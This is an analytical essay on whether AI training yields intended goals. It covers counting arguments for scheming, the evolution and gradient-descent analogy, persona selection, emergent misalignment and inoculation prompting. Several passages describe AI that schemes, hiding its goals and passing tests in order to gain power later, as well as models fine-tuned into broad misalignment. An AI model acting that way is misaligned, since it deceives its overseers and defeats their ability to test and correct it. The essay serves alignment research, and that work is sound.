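Neither version of the thesis covers how often such machines will appear. Armstrong expects a specific team to build the first AIs with specific methods, probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. The thesis is therefore useful to designers mainly as a warning that making a machine intelligent will not give it good goals. He adds that a team might install exactly the goals it specified and only later realise they were the wrong ones.

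### The counting argument for hidden goals

Carlsmith's counting argument is the most developed attempt to base a prediction on the number of possible goals. It concerns what he calls schemers, AIs that perform well in training because they expect this to help them, or other AIs, gain power later. The argument has four steps.

1. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
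2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants more paperclips, more staples or more happiness in the world, it has the same reason to score well now, provided that scoring well is a good way to gain power.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

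Carlsmith excludes models that score badly before he counts the possible goals. A cruder argument counts all possible goals and concludes that good ones are hard to produce because they are rare. Carlsmith thinks this neglects the power of selection. Factories produce cars all the time, even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

Even so, he doesn't accept the last step as it stands, because it treats every surviving model as equally likely. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we might guess Chinese, but the number of Chinese restaurants matters very little if he prefers Mexican food.

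Carlsmith also calculates how quickly selection can overcome a large ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal that scores well. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and he suggests that a large training run may have more than a million. But the calculation assumes that training selects against schemers. If schemers and non-schemers did equally well on everything that affects the weights, a million steps would leave the ratio unchanged.

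Carlsmith does find a looser argument persuasive, which he calls the "hazy counting argument" and admits is unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Taking other considerations into account, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme and trained by the standard methods of 2023.

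### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are more ways to overfit than to generalise, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce overfit networks.

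They apply this to a network trained on 992 addition problems, each with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Hardly any of those functions get even half of the remaining problems right, yet networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

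Networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but about as good as chance on anything else, and they lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds. An ordinary network in the same experiment was 98.5% accurate on new examples, so training had avoided a great many bad solutions.

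Belrose and Pope fault the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. They also doubt that a model stores its goal in a separate place, where training could put a goal such as making paperclips or staples. In their view, describing an AI's goals is a way to summarise its behaviour, so we should expect the goals that the training data illustrate. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

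The parody is a good argument against giving equal weight to every function, but it doesn't establish the 0.1% figure. Researchers discover overfitting by testing a network on new examples, and a network that can't add fails a test of addition. A competent schemer would pass such tests, because passing them is part of its plan. The record of networks generalising well shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others, but a model that behaved well for the wrong reasons would have counted as a success in that record.

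Another reply, which Evan Hubinger made, is that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. Carlsmith draws on Hubinger's earlier work on scheming. Many programs compute the same simple function, including the many made by padding the shortest one with bits that do nothing, as with the 20-bit strings above. Programs for a simple addition rule therefore outnumber those for the vast number of complicated functions that agree with it on only 992 problems, so counting programs favours generalising over overfitting. This helps only if networks favour simplicity in a similar sense, and Belrose doubts that their bias towards simple functions has anything to do with program length.

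The dispute resumed in a discussion of the essay after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025. A reviewer who had rated the essay's main point highly lowered the rating sharply after reading a comment by Steven Byrnes, who argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, so the overfitting example refutes neither. He also said that an AI able to scheme could perform well in training with any goal, so its performance can't narrow down which goal it has.

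The reviewer still wondered what the counting contributes when the weights are unequal. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value of its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident the true value is close to 0.6. The reviewer also described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes.

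Byrnes replied that scheming was far beyond an agent like that. He agreed that counting gives negligible evidence of danger if scheming is not a real option for other reasons, and he was unsure that counting was a good way to think about even the best current language models. The crux seems to be which kind of system is under discussion. If a system only learns patterns, the success of ordinary generalisation is good evidence about what it will do next, but if it has a long-term goal and understands its own training, good behaviour is much weaker evidence of what the goal is.

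Much the same disagreement came up in May 2026 in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter argued that minds that value human happiness make up a tiny share of possible minds under almost any reasonable weighting. The essay's author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the possible genomes for animals at least as clever as a mouse would give those animals legs, yet selection has made legs common. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that makes harmlessness common in the same way. The commenter had made up some figures as an illustration, with an astronomically small chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, about a 20% chance for one pretrained on human data, and perhaps 50% after post-training. Although the commenter was defending counting, these figures make the chance of friendliness depend almost entirely on the details of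 training.

### Whether training passes on what developers want

Belrose expects future AIs to be much more aligned than humans are, because developers will have far more control over them than anyone has over people. Developers choose the data and the scoring, which gives them direct control over which behaviour gets reinforced. But their intentions narrow the range of likely minds only if training turns those intentions into the AI's goals.

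Suppose developers want the human setting on all ten features, but their scoring responds to only eight, and training produces the human setting on those eight. If the other two are set at random, the chance of getting the human setting on all ten is 25%, as before. If learning from human text gives each of the two a 90% chance of the human setting, the figure rises to 81%. If the scoring is faulty and reliably rewards the wrong setting on even one feature, the figure falls to zero.

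*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, combines the two influences in a way that resembles Bayes' rule. Each possible motive starts with some weight, and training then strengthens motives that lead to rewarded behaviour. The motives developers intend may start with a high weight, since human writing and the developers' documents make them salient. But if a model can sometimes get more reward by disobeying instructions, training will select against a motive to follow them. Developers also test models before release and change the training if they dislike the results, which can work against motives the rewards alone would favour.

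Several motives can survive all of this. A model might want reward, or want power later, or have a jumble of narrower habits that together score well. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results after release, depending on what motivated it. It also concedes that the behavioral selection model omits an important influence, the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that several goals may be consistent with the same rewards. It says the likelihood that a model will deliberately disempower people to pursue a hidden goal "ranges from very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's biases and how developers use it. The evidence doesn't obviously support a narrower range.

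The pessimists' argument is also incomplete, because even if most of the goals that fit the training are misaligned, it doesn't follow that most of them are disastrous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. He also argues that the standard examples of training gone wrong come largely from very simple systems, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but instead collected keys and ignored the chests. When he told GPT-4o, by then an old model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

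Thorstad concludes that language models are much less likely than simpler systems to take a badly worded goal literally. When a model responds to the intended goal instead, its answer is good evidence that it understood what the instruction left out. The answer is weaker evidence about the model's final goals, because a model that was hiding its real goals would give the same one.

Better evidence would come from situations in which the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin worked because the researchers could see that "go right" and "get the coin" had always led to the same behaviour, and could separate the two. Developers who want to pass on a final goal such as kindness have to think of the goals that could be mistaken for it, then find situations that separate them without the model detecting the test.

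## Is gradient descent a filter like natural selection?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve behaviour through many small changes, and both respond to what a system does, not directly to its motives. Their mathematics is also closely related. If they were the same process at different speeds, the motives of evolved animals would be good evidence about the motives of trained networks. But selection favours kindness only under certain conditions, such as when animals deal with relatives or with partners they will meet again, and most of these conditions are absent when developers train a network.

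### The two update rules

Gradient descent changes a network's weights by the rule

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error.

The error is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The step size controls how far the weights move.

Suppose a network has one weight, x, and its error is (x − 3)². The gradient is then 2(x − 3). At x = 0 the gradient is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the next step moves the weight to 1.08. The steps get shorter as x approaches 3, where the gradient is zero and the weight stops moving.

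In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande published a similar rule for the traits of a population:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of the population's average traits, such as height or boldness, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The selection gradient, ∇ln W̄, lists how fast the logarithm of mean fitness would rise if each average increased slightly. G is a table of how much each trait varies for genetic reasons and how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another. According to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013), such models assume that many genes affect each trait and that the traits follow a bell curve.

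Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, derives Lande's equation for a single trait from a rule that animal breeders use. Breeders predict how much the offspring's average will change by multiplying the parents' advantage over the population average by the trait's heritability, the inherited share of its variance. Suppose a breeder picks foxes that score 2 points above average for tameness, and heritability is 0.35, Trut's estimate of the genetic share for defensive responses. The pups' average then rises by 0.7. Rogers shows that the parents' advantage equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Dividing that covariance by the trait's total variance gives the slope of fitness against the trait, which Lande's equation multiplies by the inherited variance. If the total variance is 4, the slope is 2/4, or 0.5, and the inherited variance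 is 0.35 × 4, or 1.4. Their product is again 0.7.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". It has a plus sign where gradient descent has a minus because selection raises fitness and training lowers error. The more important difference is G, which can turn a population away from the steepest path. Suppose boldness and sociability each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so genes that make an animal bolder usually make it more sociable too. If the selection gradient is 0.1 for boldness and −0.05 for sociability, average sociability changes by

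0.8 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = +0.03.

Sociability rises even though selection acts against it. Plain gradient descent, given the same two slopes, would have lowered it. An evolved drive may therefore have spread because it shared genes with something useful.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits both rules into one formula, in which change equals a force multiplied by a metric, plus a bias and noise. The force is usually the slope of performance, and the metric rescales it, as G does in natural selection. The bias includes momentum, which many training methods carry over from earlier steps. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, and it does not predict which traits will appear. Grimmer objects that it sorts algorithms into categories without showing which biological process could carry them out. It is also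 of limited use for studying drives, because it applies equally well to robots that evolve honest signals and robots that evolve misleading ones.

### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove a more specific result. They add a small random number to every weight of one neural network, drawing the numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the error doesn't rise, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restore the old weights. With a larger β, they keep fewer harmful mutations.

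As the mutations become very small, the weights come to follow gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If raising a single weight increases the error at a rate g, the procedure accepts every mutation that lowers the weight, but accepts a mutation that raises it by ε with a probability of only about 1 − βgε. If it accepted every mutation, the upward and downward moves would cancel on average. Because it rejects some upward moves, the weight moves by −g × βσ²/2 on average. This is a gradient descent step, although the procedure never calculates the gradient.

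If the procedure rejects every mutation that increases the error, it matches clipped gradient descent, in which the length of a step hardly depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result by training two networks, with 90 and 7,489 weights, to reproduce a sine wave. Individual evolutionary runs strayed to either side of gradient descent's path, but the average of 1,000 runs with the small network, or 100 with the large one, stayed close to it. The match worsened as the mutations grew, and it failed when they were large enough.

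The exact result holds only under several conditions:

- The mutations must be vanishingly small.
- The error must depend in a fixed way on the network's weights.
- The noise disappears only in an average over independent runs from the same starting point.
- The procedure changes a single network by itself, with no population.

Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, including some with communicating populations, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. This restriction matters a great deal for drives. In the experiments with signalling robots, a robot's score depended on what the others did, and the outcome varied with whether they were its clones. Hamilton's rule and the calculations about repeated dealings also require at least two individuals. The theorem therefore equates gradient descent with the evolution of a solitary lineage that has no relatives, partners or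 competitors, which is not how social animals evolved.

Biologists may object for a different reason. Grimmer calls the result "scientifically inert" for them because the rule for accepting mutations comes from physics and has no counterpart in population genetics. He credits Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) with a more faithful link. They start from an established model of mutation and arrive at stochastic gradient descent, the common version that estimates the gradient from a sample of examples. Grimmer's own proof covers many of the more advanced training methods, provided they include a particular kind of random drift. It covers Adam, a widely used method, only after he alters its momentum term. But his proof is for populations that reproduce asexually, so it also describes something much simpler than primate evolution.

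### Differences that affect drives

The equations describe how each process climbs. They leave open what it is climbing and what kind of thing it changes on the way.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns | The network's own weights |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | A low error or high reward, as developers define it |
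| Who else affects the result | Relatives, partners and rivals | Usually nobody |
| What follows a failure | Fewer descendants, and perhaps the end of the lineage | A small change to the weights, after which training continues |
| What the next round inherits | Genes and, in some species, culture | All the weights |

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* emphasizes the first row most. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it is repetitive. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up about 2,700 times as much space. Natural selection also adds only a handful of bits of information per generation.

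Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome's limited capacity helped make people kind. Human ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that build real friends are a simple way to achieve that. The genome had no room for a full guide to lying, and our ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate conversation patterns in a model, so a simple solution such as real friendship is less necessary.

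The argument is plausible, but it leaves out learning. A small genome limits what evolution can build in directly, but adult behaviour also depends on what a person learns during their life. Genes don't need to specify how to lie, for example, because people learn to do it.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's theory that one part of the brain, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful content and learns throughout life. In his theory, genes mostly fix another part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies the rewards and penalties that determine what the first part learns. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception, although the learning parts of their brains are built in much the same way.

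The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can reward things they cannot represent. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist will probably feel shame, but no gene contains the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict when the fixed circuits are about to react, and so attach old reactions to new concepts. Many details are speculative, but there is evidence that fixed circuits contribute to social motives. For instance, Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and so drive mice to seek company.

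If Byrnes is right, evolution made people sociable largely by building training signals into each brain. A language model's training signals are the error measures and reward scores its developers provide, and none of these has to reward company or penalize isolation. A trained model could still learn to behave sociably, but the cause would have to be something else in its training.

Training also lacks most of the conditions that led natural selection to favour helping others. Gradient descent updates one network, which has no offspring or siblings. In pretraining, the text is already written, so nothing the network does can be reciprocated. The quantities in the earlier formulas, such as relatedness and the chance of another round, don't correspond to anything in training.

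This reflects common practice, which developers could change. They could train several copies of a network together and reward each copy for beating the others, or reward the group for its joint result, which would resemble the colonies of cloned robots whose signals were the most reliable. The supplement warns against trying to recover human values by putting AIs in an imitation of tribal life, because a different optimiser might find a different solution even in the same surroundings. The robot experiments support this warning, since populations under identical selection settled on different signalling systems.

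Training looks more like animal breeding than natural selection because the designer controls the objective and the data. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this comparison using dogs. Breeders controlled which animals reproduced and the surroundings they lived in. Dogs now have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Developers likewise choose the text and the tasks, and they can reward behavior that would never have been an advantage in nature.

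The same essay argues that this control also gives developers an advantage over parents. Human brains sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good, and nobody can simply switch those rewards off, while developers can leave them out. However, breeders can observe a dog for years in the home where it will live, and they never have to deal with a dog cleverer than they are. The essay admits that a superintelligent dog might not be safe either, because it might replace people with owners that suited it better.

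### When two solutions have the same error

When two solutions have equal errors, the error gives no basis for gradient descent to favor either one. For example, an agent whose trainers wanted it to collect a coin in a video game learned to go right instead.

Suppose an agent gives a move *a* points if it leads towards the coin and *b* points if it leads to the right. Training pushes the total towards 1. While the coin is always on the right, good moves get both *a* and *b* points, so the error is (*a* + *b* − 1)². The gradient is the same for *a* and *b*, so gradient descent raises them equally.

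| Starting weights (a, b) | Weights after training (a, b) | Error in training | What happens when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | Left and right tie |
| 0.4, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | The agent goes for the coin |
| 0, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0 | The agent goes right |

More training on the same examples would change nothing, because the gradient is zero in every row. The starting weights determined which agent emerged.

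Natural selection leaves similar gaps. For example, either pleasure in eating or fear of starving would get an animal to eat. Chance, or selection on a genetically linked trait, can then determine which motive becomes common.

In real networks, the design matters as well as the starting weights. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises work by Vallé-Perez and colleagues, who gave untrained networks random weights and found that they were more likely to compute simple yes-or-no functions than complex ones. Since patterns in the real world also tend to be simple, this preference helps explain why trained networks do well on examples they have not seen. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) names the preference after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

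A tiny network can have such a preference before any training. Suppose it has two inputs, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and it outputs yes if the weights of the active inputs add up to more than zero. We test it with only the first input active, then only the second, then both. The three outputs can form eight patterns, and the weights have nine possible settings. Four settings produce no all three times, five other patterns come from one setting each, and the last two patterns never occur. Random weights therefore produce no all three times in 44% of cases, compared with 12.5% if every pattern were equally likely.

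The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions but says that natural selection favours them much more strongly. The two biases are hard to compare because simplicity means something different for genomes and networks. A small change to a genome can alter how a whole brain grows, while what is simple for a network depends on its architecture and what it has already learned, so the same motive could be easy to build in one and hard to build in the other.

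The layout also limits how many steps a network can compute in sequence. The supplement estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 126 layers, performs at most about 500 sequential steps for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and continue from there. Pretraining should therefore favour habits that work within a few hundred steps over plans that need long reasoning without writing. Later models can reason for more steps by writing at length, so this limit is a weak guide to what goals they might develop.

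Random noise may bias both natural selection and gradient descent toward robust solutions. According to Grimmer, digital organisms with high mutation rates evolved to tolerate mutations, even when a more fragile design would have had higher fitness. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest. Kucharavy and colleagues compare it to the flat regions in which networks can settle, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. This is one of the few places where the formal link between the two processes suggests something about what they produce, but it concerns robustness, and a selfish motive could be as robust as a kind one.

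A network's bias toward learning some functions over others matters most when several motives would produce the same training error. For example, an assistant might answer equally well whether it cared about users or only about its score. Researchers know something about which functions networks tend to learn, but they have not established whether caring about people is among the simpler ones.

### When developers choose among finished models

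Developers also train several versions of a model, test them, discard some and build on the rest. This filter is more like natural selection than gradient descent is, because developers keep or reject whole models according to how they behave. New versions also resemble earlier ones when developers reuse the same data and methods.

The second filter transmits very little information by comparison. Picking the best of 1,000 runs conveys at most about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and developers can't afford 1,000 full-sized runs. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope points out that putting most of the computing into one large run is more efficient. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. Selection among runs therefore mostly settles broad features of the design and training, and gradient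 descent determines the rest.

Those few bits can still matter if they concern motives. Suppose 50 of 100 runs produce models that care about users, and the other 50 produce models that only act as if they did. If a test passes all the caring models and catches half of the others, 75 models remain, and the share that care rises from 50% to 67%. If the test catches none of the others, the share stays at 50%. Repeating the test would not help if a model that passes once always passes.

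Developers who adjust training until a model passes their tests may remove the behaviour that revealed a bad motive but leave the motive in place. Natural selection can also favour animals that only look helpful, but animals are tested throughout their lives, and partners harmed by cheats eventually caught some of them. Developers test a model for a shorter time before release, though they can continue to monitor it afterwards.

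### The evolution analogy and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that an AI may end up wanting something its makers never intended. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, the argument is in their book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Natural selection optimised people for reproduction alone, but people use condoms because they pursue proxies for reproduction, such as sex, as ends in themselves. So developers who optimise a network for one thing should expect an agent that wants something else.

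*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for people to betray. The essay allows that the argument can be restated without goals, by treating fitness as a negative error and claiming only that people do not try to minimise the error that shaped them. The essay also objects that evolution does not produce individual brains. This objection is harder to avoid, and Byrnes and Pope both build on it.

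In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes says the analogy requires three things of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. An automated search must find the system. The search must do most of the designing, so that people can't explain how the system works. And the system must be intelligent without the search still running, just as a person can answer a question without further evolution.

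Byrnes expects at least one of these to be missing. He notes that engineers did not breed flying machines and that people wrote every well-known learning algorithm. Automated search suits programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as those that label images. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and are based on fairly simple principles. He therefore prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and learning within a lifetime to training. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers, and gradient descent to the learning in a child's brain.

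The objection fits some possible systems better than it fits today's. Byrnes was writing when GPT-3 was a leading model, and he doubted that a model of that type would be enough for AGI by itself. Developers still write the learning algorithm for language models, as he said they would. But all three of his ingredients are present to a considerable degree: gradient descent finds the computation the model performs with its weights, nobody fully understands the result, and the model can answer questions after the search has stopped. Byrnes also says he has no idea whether his alternative would be safer, so his objection to the comparison offers no reassurance about the outcome.

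Pope objects that evolution worked on two levels with very unequal resources. By his rough estimate, a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one update to the genes, and death erases what the brain learned, whereas gradient descent keeps what the network has learned. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents.

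He also denies that people are an example of a system trained in one environment and used in another. Modern people learn from birth in modern surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data. On this view, people's use of contraception does not show how a trained network will behave in a new situation.

Pope is right about brains, but his point doesn't apply to the circuits that make sugar and sex rewarding. Those circuits evolved in one environment and now operate in another, where they help lead people to drink sweetened drinks and use contraception. In AI training, the developers' scoring system plays the same role. A model could learn something unintended when a score that worked well on one set of tasks is used on a new set. Unlike evolution, though, developers can notice this and rewrite the score within days.

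Control over gradient descent is also finer than control over genes. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not give them a desire for it, but a language model can describe what its developers want before they begin to train its behavior. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that this early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives. He adds that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

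### Which conclusions survive

None of these objections refutes the claim that training for a result need not produce an agent that wants that result. The claim follows from the fact that different motives can produce equal training error, and the agent that ran past its coin demonstrated it in a trained network. Human evolution is a memorable illustration of the claim, but it is no longer needed as support.

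We can't use evolution to estimate how badly AI training will go wrong. Evolution failed to make people want descendants above all else for reasons that don't apply to training, including a tiny genome and ancestors with no concept of fitness. Anyone who thinks that AI training will usually produce a disastrous mismatch in goals, or that developers' finer control will usually prevent one, needs evidence from trained networks.

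Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that we should not expect human friendship to recur in AIs. This claim is compatible with their analogy, although it relies on the differences between evolution and training and the analogy relies on what they share. Both processes shape systems according to their behaviour, which creates the risk of a mismatch. But friendship came from relatives, lasting partnerships and perhaps a small genome, which training lacks, so there is good reason not to expect it to arise in AIs for the reasons it arose in humans.

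Gradient descent is therefore a selection filter, but it doesn't select for the things that made social animals social. As the biased-sample argument holds, the fact that intelligence and prosocial drives occur together in those animals is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. Developers can reward kind behaviour directly, as the breeders of Siberian foxes did, and choose examples that teach it. Whether this makes kindness a final goal or only a reliable performance depends on the solutions networks tend to learn and on the training data.

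## How could human text pass human drives to a language model?

People wrote nearly all the text that a language model learns to predict, and their drives evolved by natural selection. The model might therefore pick up these drives from the text, even though its training lacks the conditions that produced them in people.

### Why predicting text requires a model of people

A network needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network can't reliably continue without something like a method for multiplying large numbers.

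Predicting text about people requires something similar. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story about two former colleagues. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. David has to choose between helping a friend and pursuing his own ambition, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a network needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David knows and what each of them wants. The same is true of letters, speeches and arguments on web forums, where the network also has to infer who is writing.

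A persona is a character that a language model can simulate, with traits, beliefs and aims. The text so far seldom settles which persona will produce the next words, so a good prediction averages over the possibilities:

P(next words | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(next words | persona, context).

Each persona's prediction counts in proportion to how probable that persona is, given the context. Suppose the story so far gives a 40% probability that David is a loyal friend and a 60% probability that he puts his career first. If a loyal David would write a lukewarm reference 5% of the time and a careerist one 70% of the time, the probability of a lukewarm reference is

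0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.44.

Once he writes one in the story, the probability that he puts his career first rises to 0.42/0.44, or 95%, and the network should predict the rest of the story accordingly. Nobody programs this calculation into a network, and the network may only approximate it. But a network that tracks motives in roughly this way will predict human writing better than one that doesn't.

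So far this is only knowledge about drives. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a network that predicts angry letters well is not necessarily angry. Human drives can affect what an AI system does only if the system acts as one of these characters.

### The persona selection model

Developers can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant without further training. They give it a text laid out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and let it write the assistant's lines. In a short account for general readers, Anthropic calls this stage pure roleplay. Post-training then makes the assistant's lines more helpful, accurate and harmless.

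According to the persona selection model, the network is still simulating a character after post-training. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that simulates it, much as one distinguishes Hamlet from Shakespeare. Post-training refines the Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals, which largely determine how the system behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work by Andreas (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025).

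The model predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Descriptions should work as well as demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, trained a language model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the language model wrote in German, although no training example had demonstrated this. This matters for how drives could be passed on, because most of what pretraining text contains about people is description.

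### What insecure code suggests about its author

Suppose the Assistant is either honest or malicious, and that the malicious persona starts with a probability of 1%. A user asks for some code and doesn't mention security. The malicious persona would write insecure code 50% of the time, and the honest one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. If a training example shows the Assistant writing insecure code, the probability that it is malicious becomes

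(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0050/0.0149 = 34%.

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on computer security, and both personas would comply 95% of the time. The same code is then no evidence of which persona wrote it, so the probability stays at 1%.

Jan Betley and colleagues found this pattern in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the experiment that Aaronson discussed. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The researchers use the term emergent misalignment for bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. It largely disappeared when they changed the requests in the training examples so that the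 user wanted insecure code for teaching.

The effect also occurs outside morality. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States had 38 states. A writer who uses such names is more likely to have lived in the nineteenth century.

The arithmetic fits the direction of these results better than their size. If training examples counted as independent evidence, a second piece of insecure code would raise the probability of malice from 34% to 96%, and 6,000 would leave no doubt. But Betley's models still gave acceptable answers to most questions. Gradient descent therefore does not shift a model toward a persona in the way this simple use of Bayes' rule predicts. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence does not support the strictest version of the comparison between training and Bayesian updating.

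Careless programmers also write a lot of insecure code, so malice isn't the only explanation for it. Adding a careless persona changes the result considerably.

| Persona | Probability before the example | Chance of writing insecure code | Probability after the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 8% |
| Careless | 20% | 25% | 79% |
| Careful and honest | 79% | 1% | 13% |

Malice still becomes eight times as likely, but carelessness explains most of the insecure code. How much the probability of each persona should rise depends on how deliberate the flaws look, and nobody measured that before the experiment. Someone who expected no emergent misalignment could have chosen numbers that predicted none. The persona account explained the result afterwards, which is only moderate evidence for it.

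Evidence from inside a network is harder to fit to an explanation after the fact. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when training made the model broadly misaligned. Amplifying the pattern produced more misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it produced less. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This suggests that training on bad behaviour strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from text.

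### Inoculation prompting

If bad behaviour spreads because of what it implies about the Assistant, changing the context should limit the spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed it when they tested the model.

They first tested two harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

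Tan and colleagues then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One consisted of insecure code and another of cheating to get high scores. In the third, an assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

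The wording mattered. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked. A very similar placebo that did not mention the errors and a meaningless string of characters both failed.

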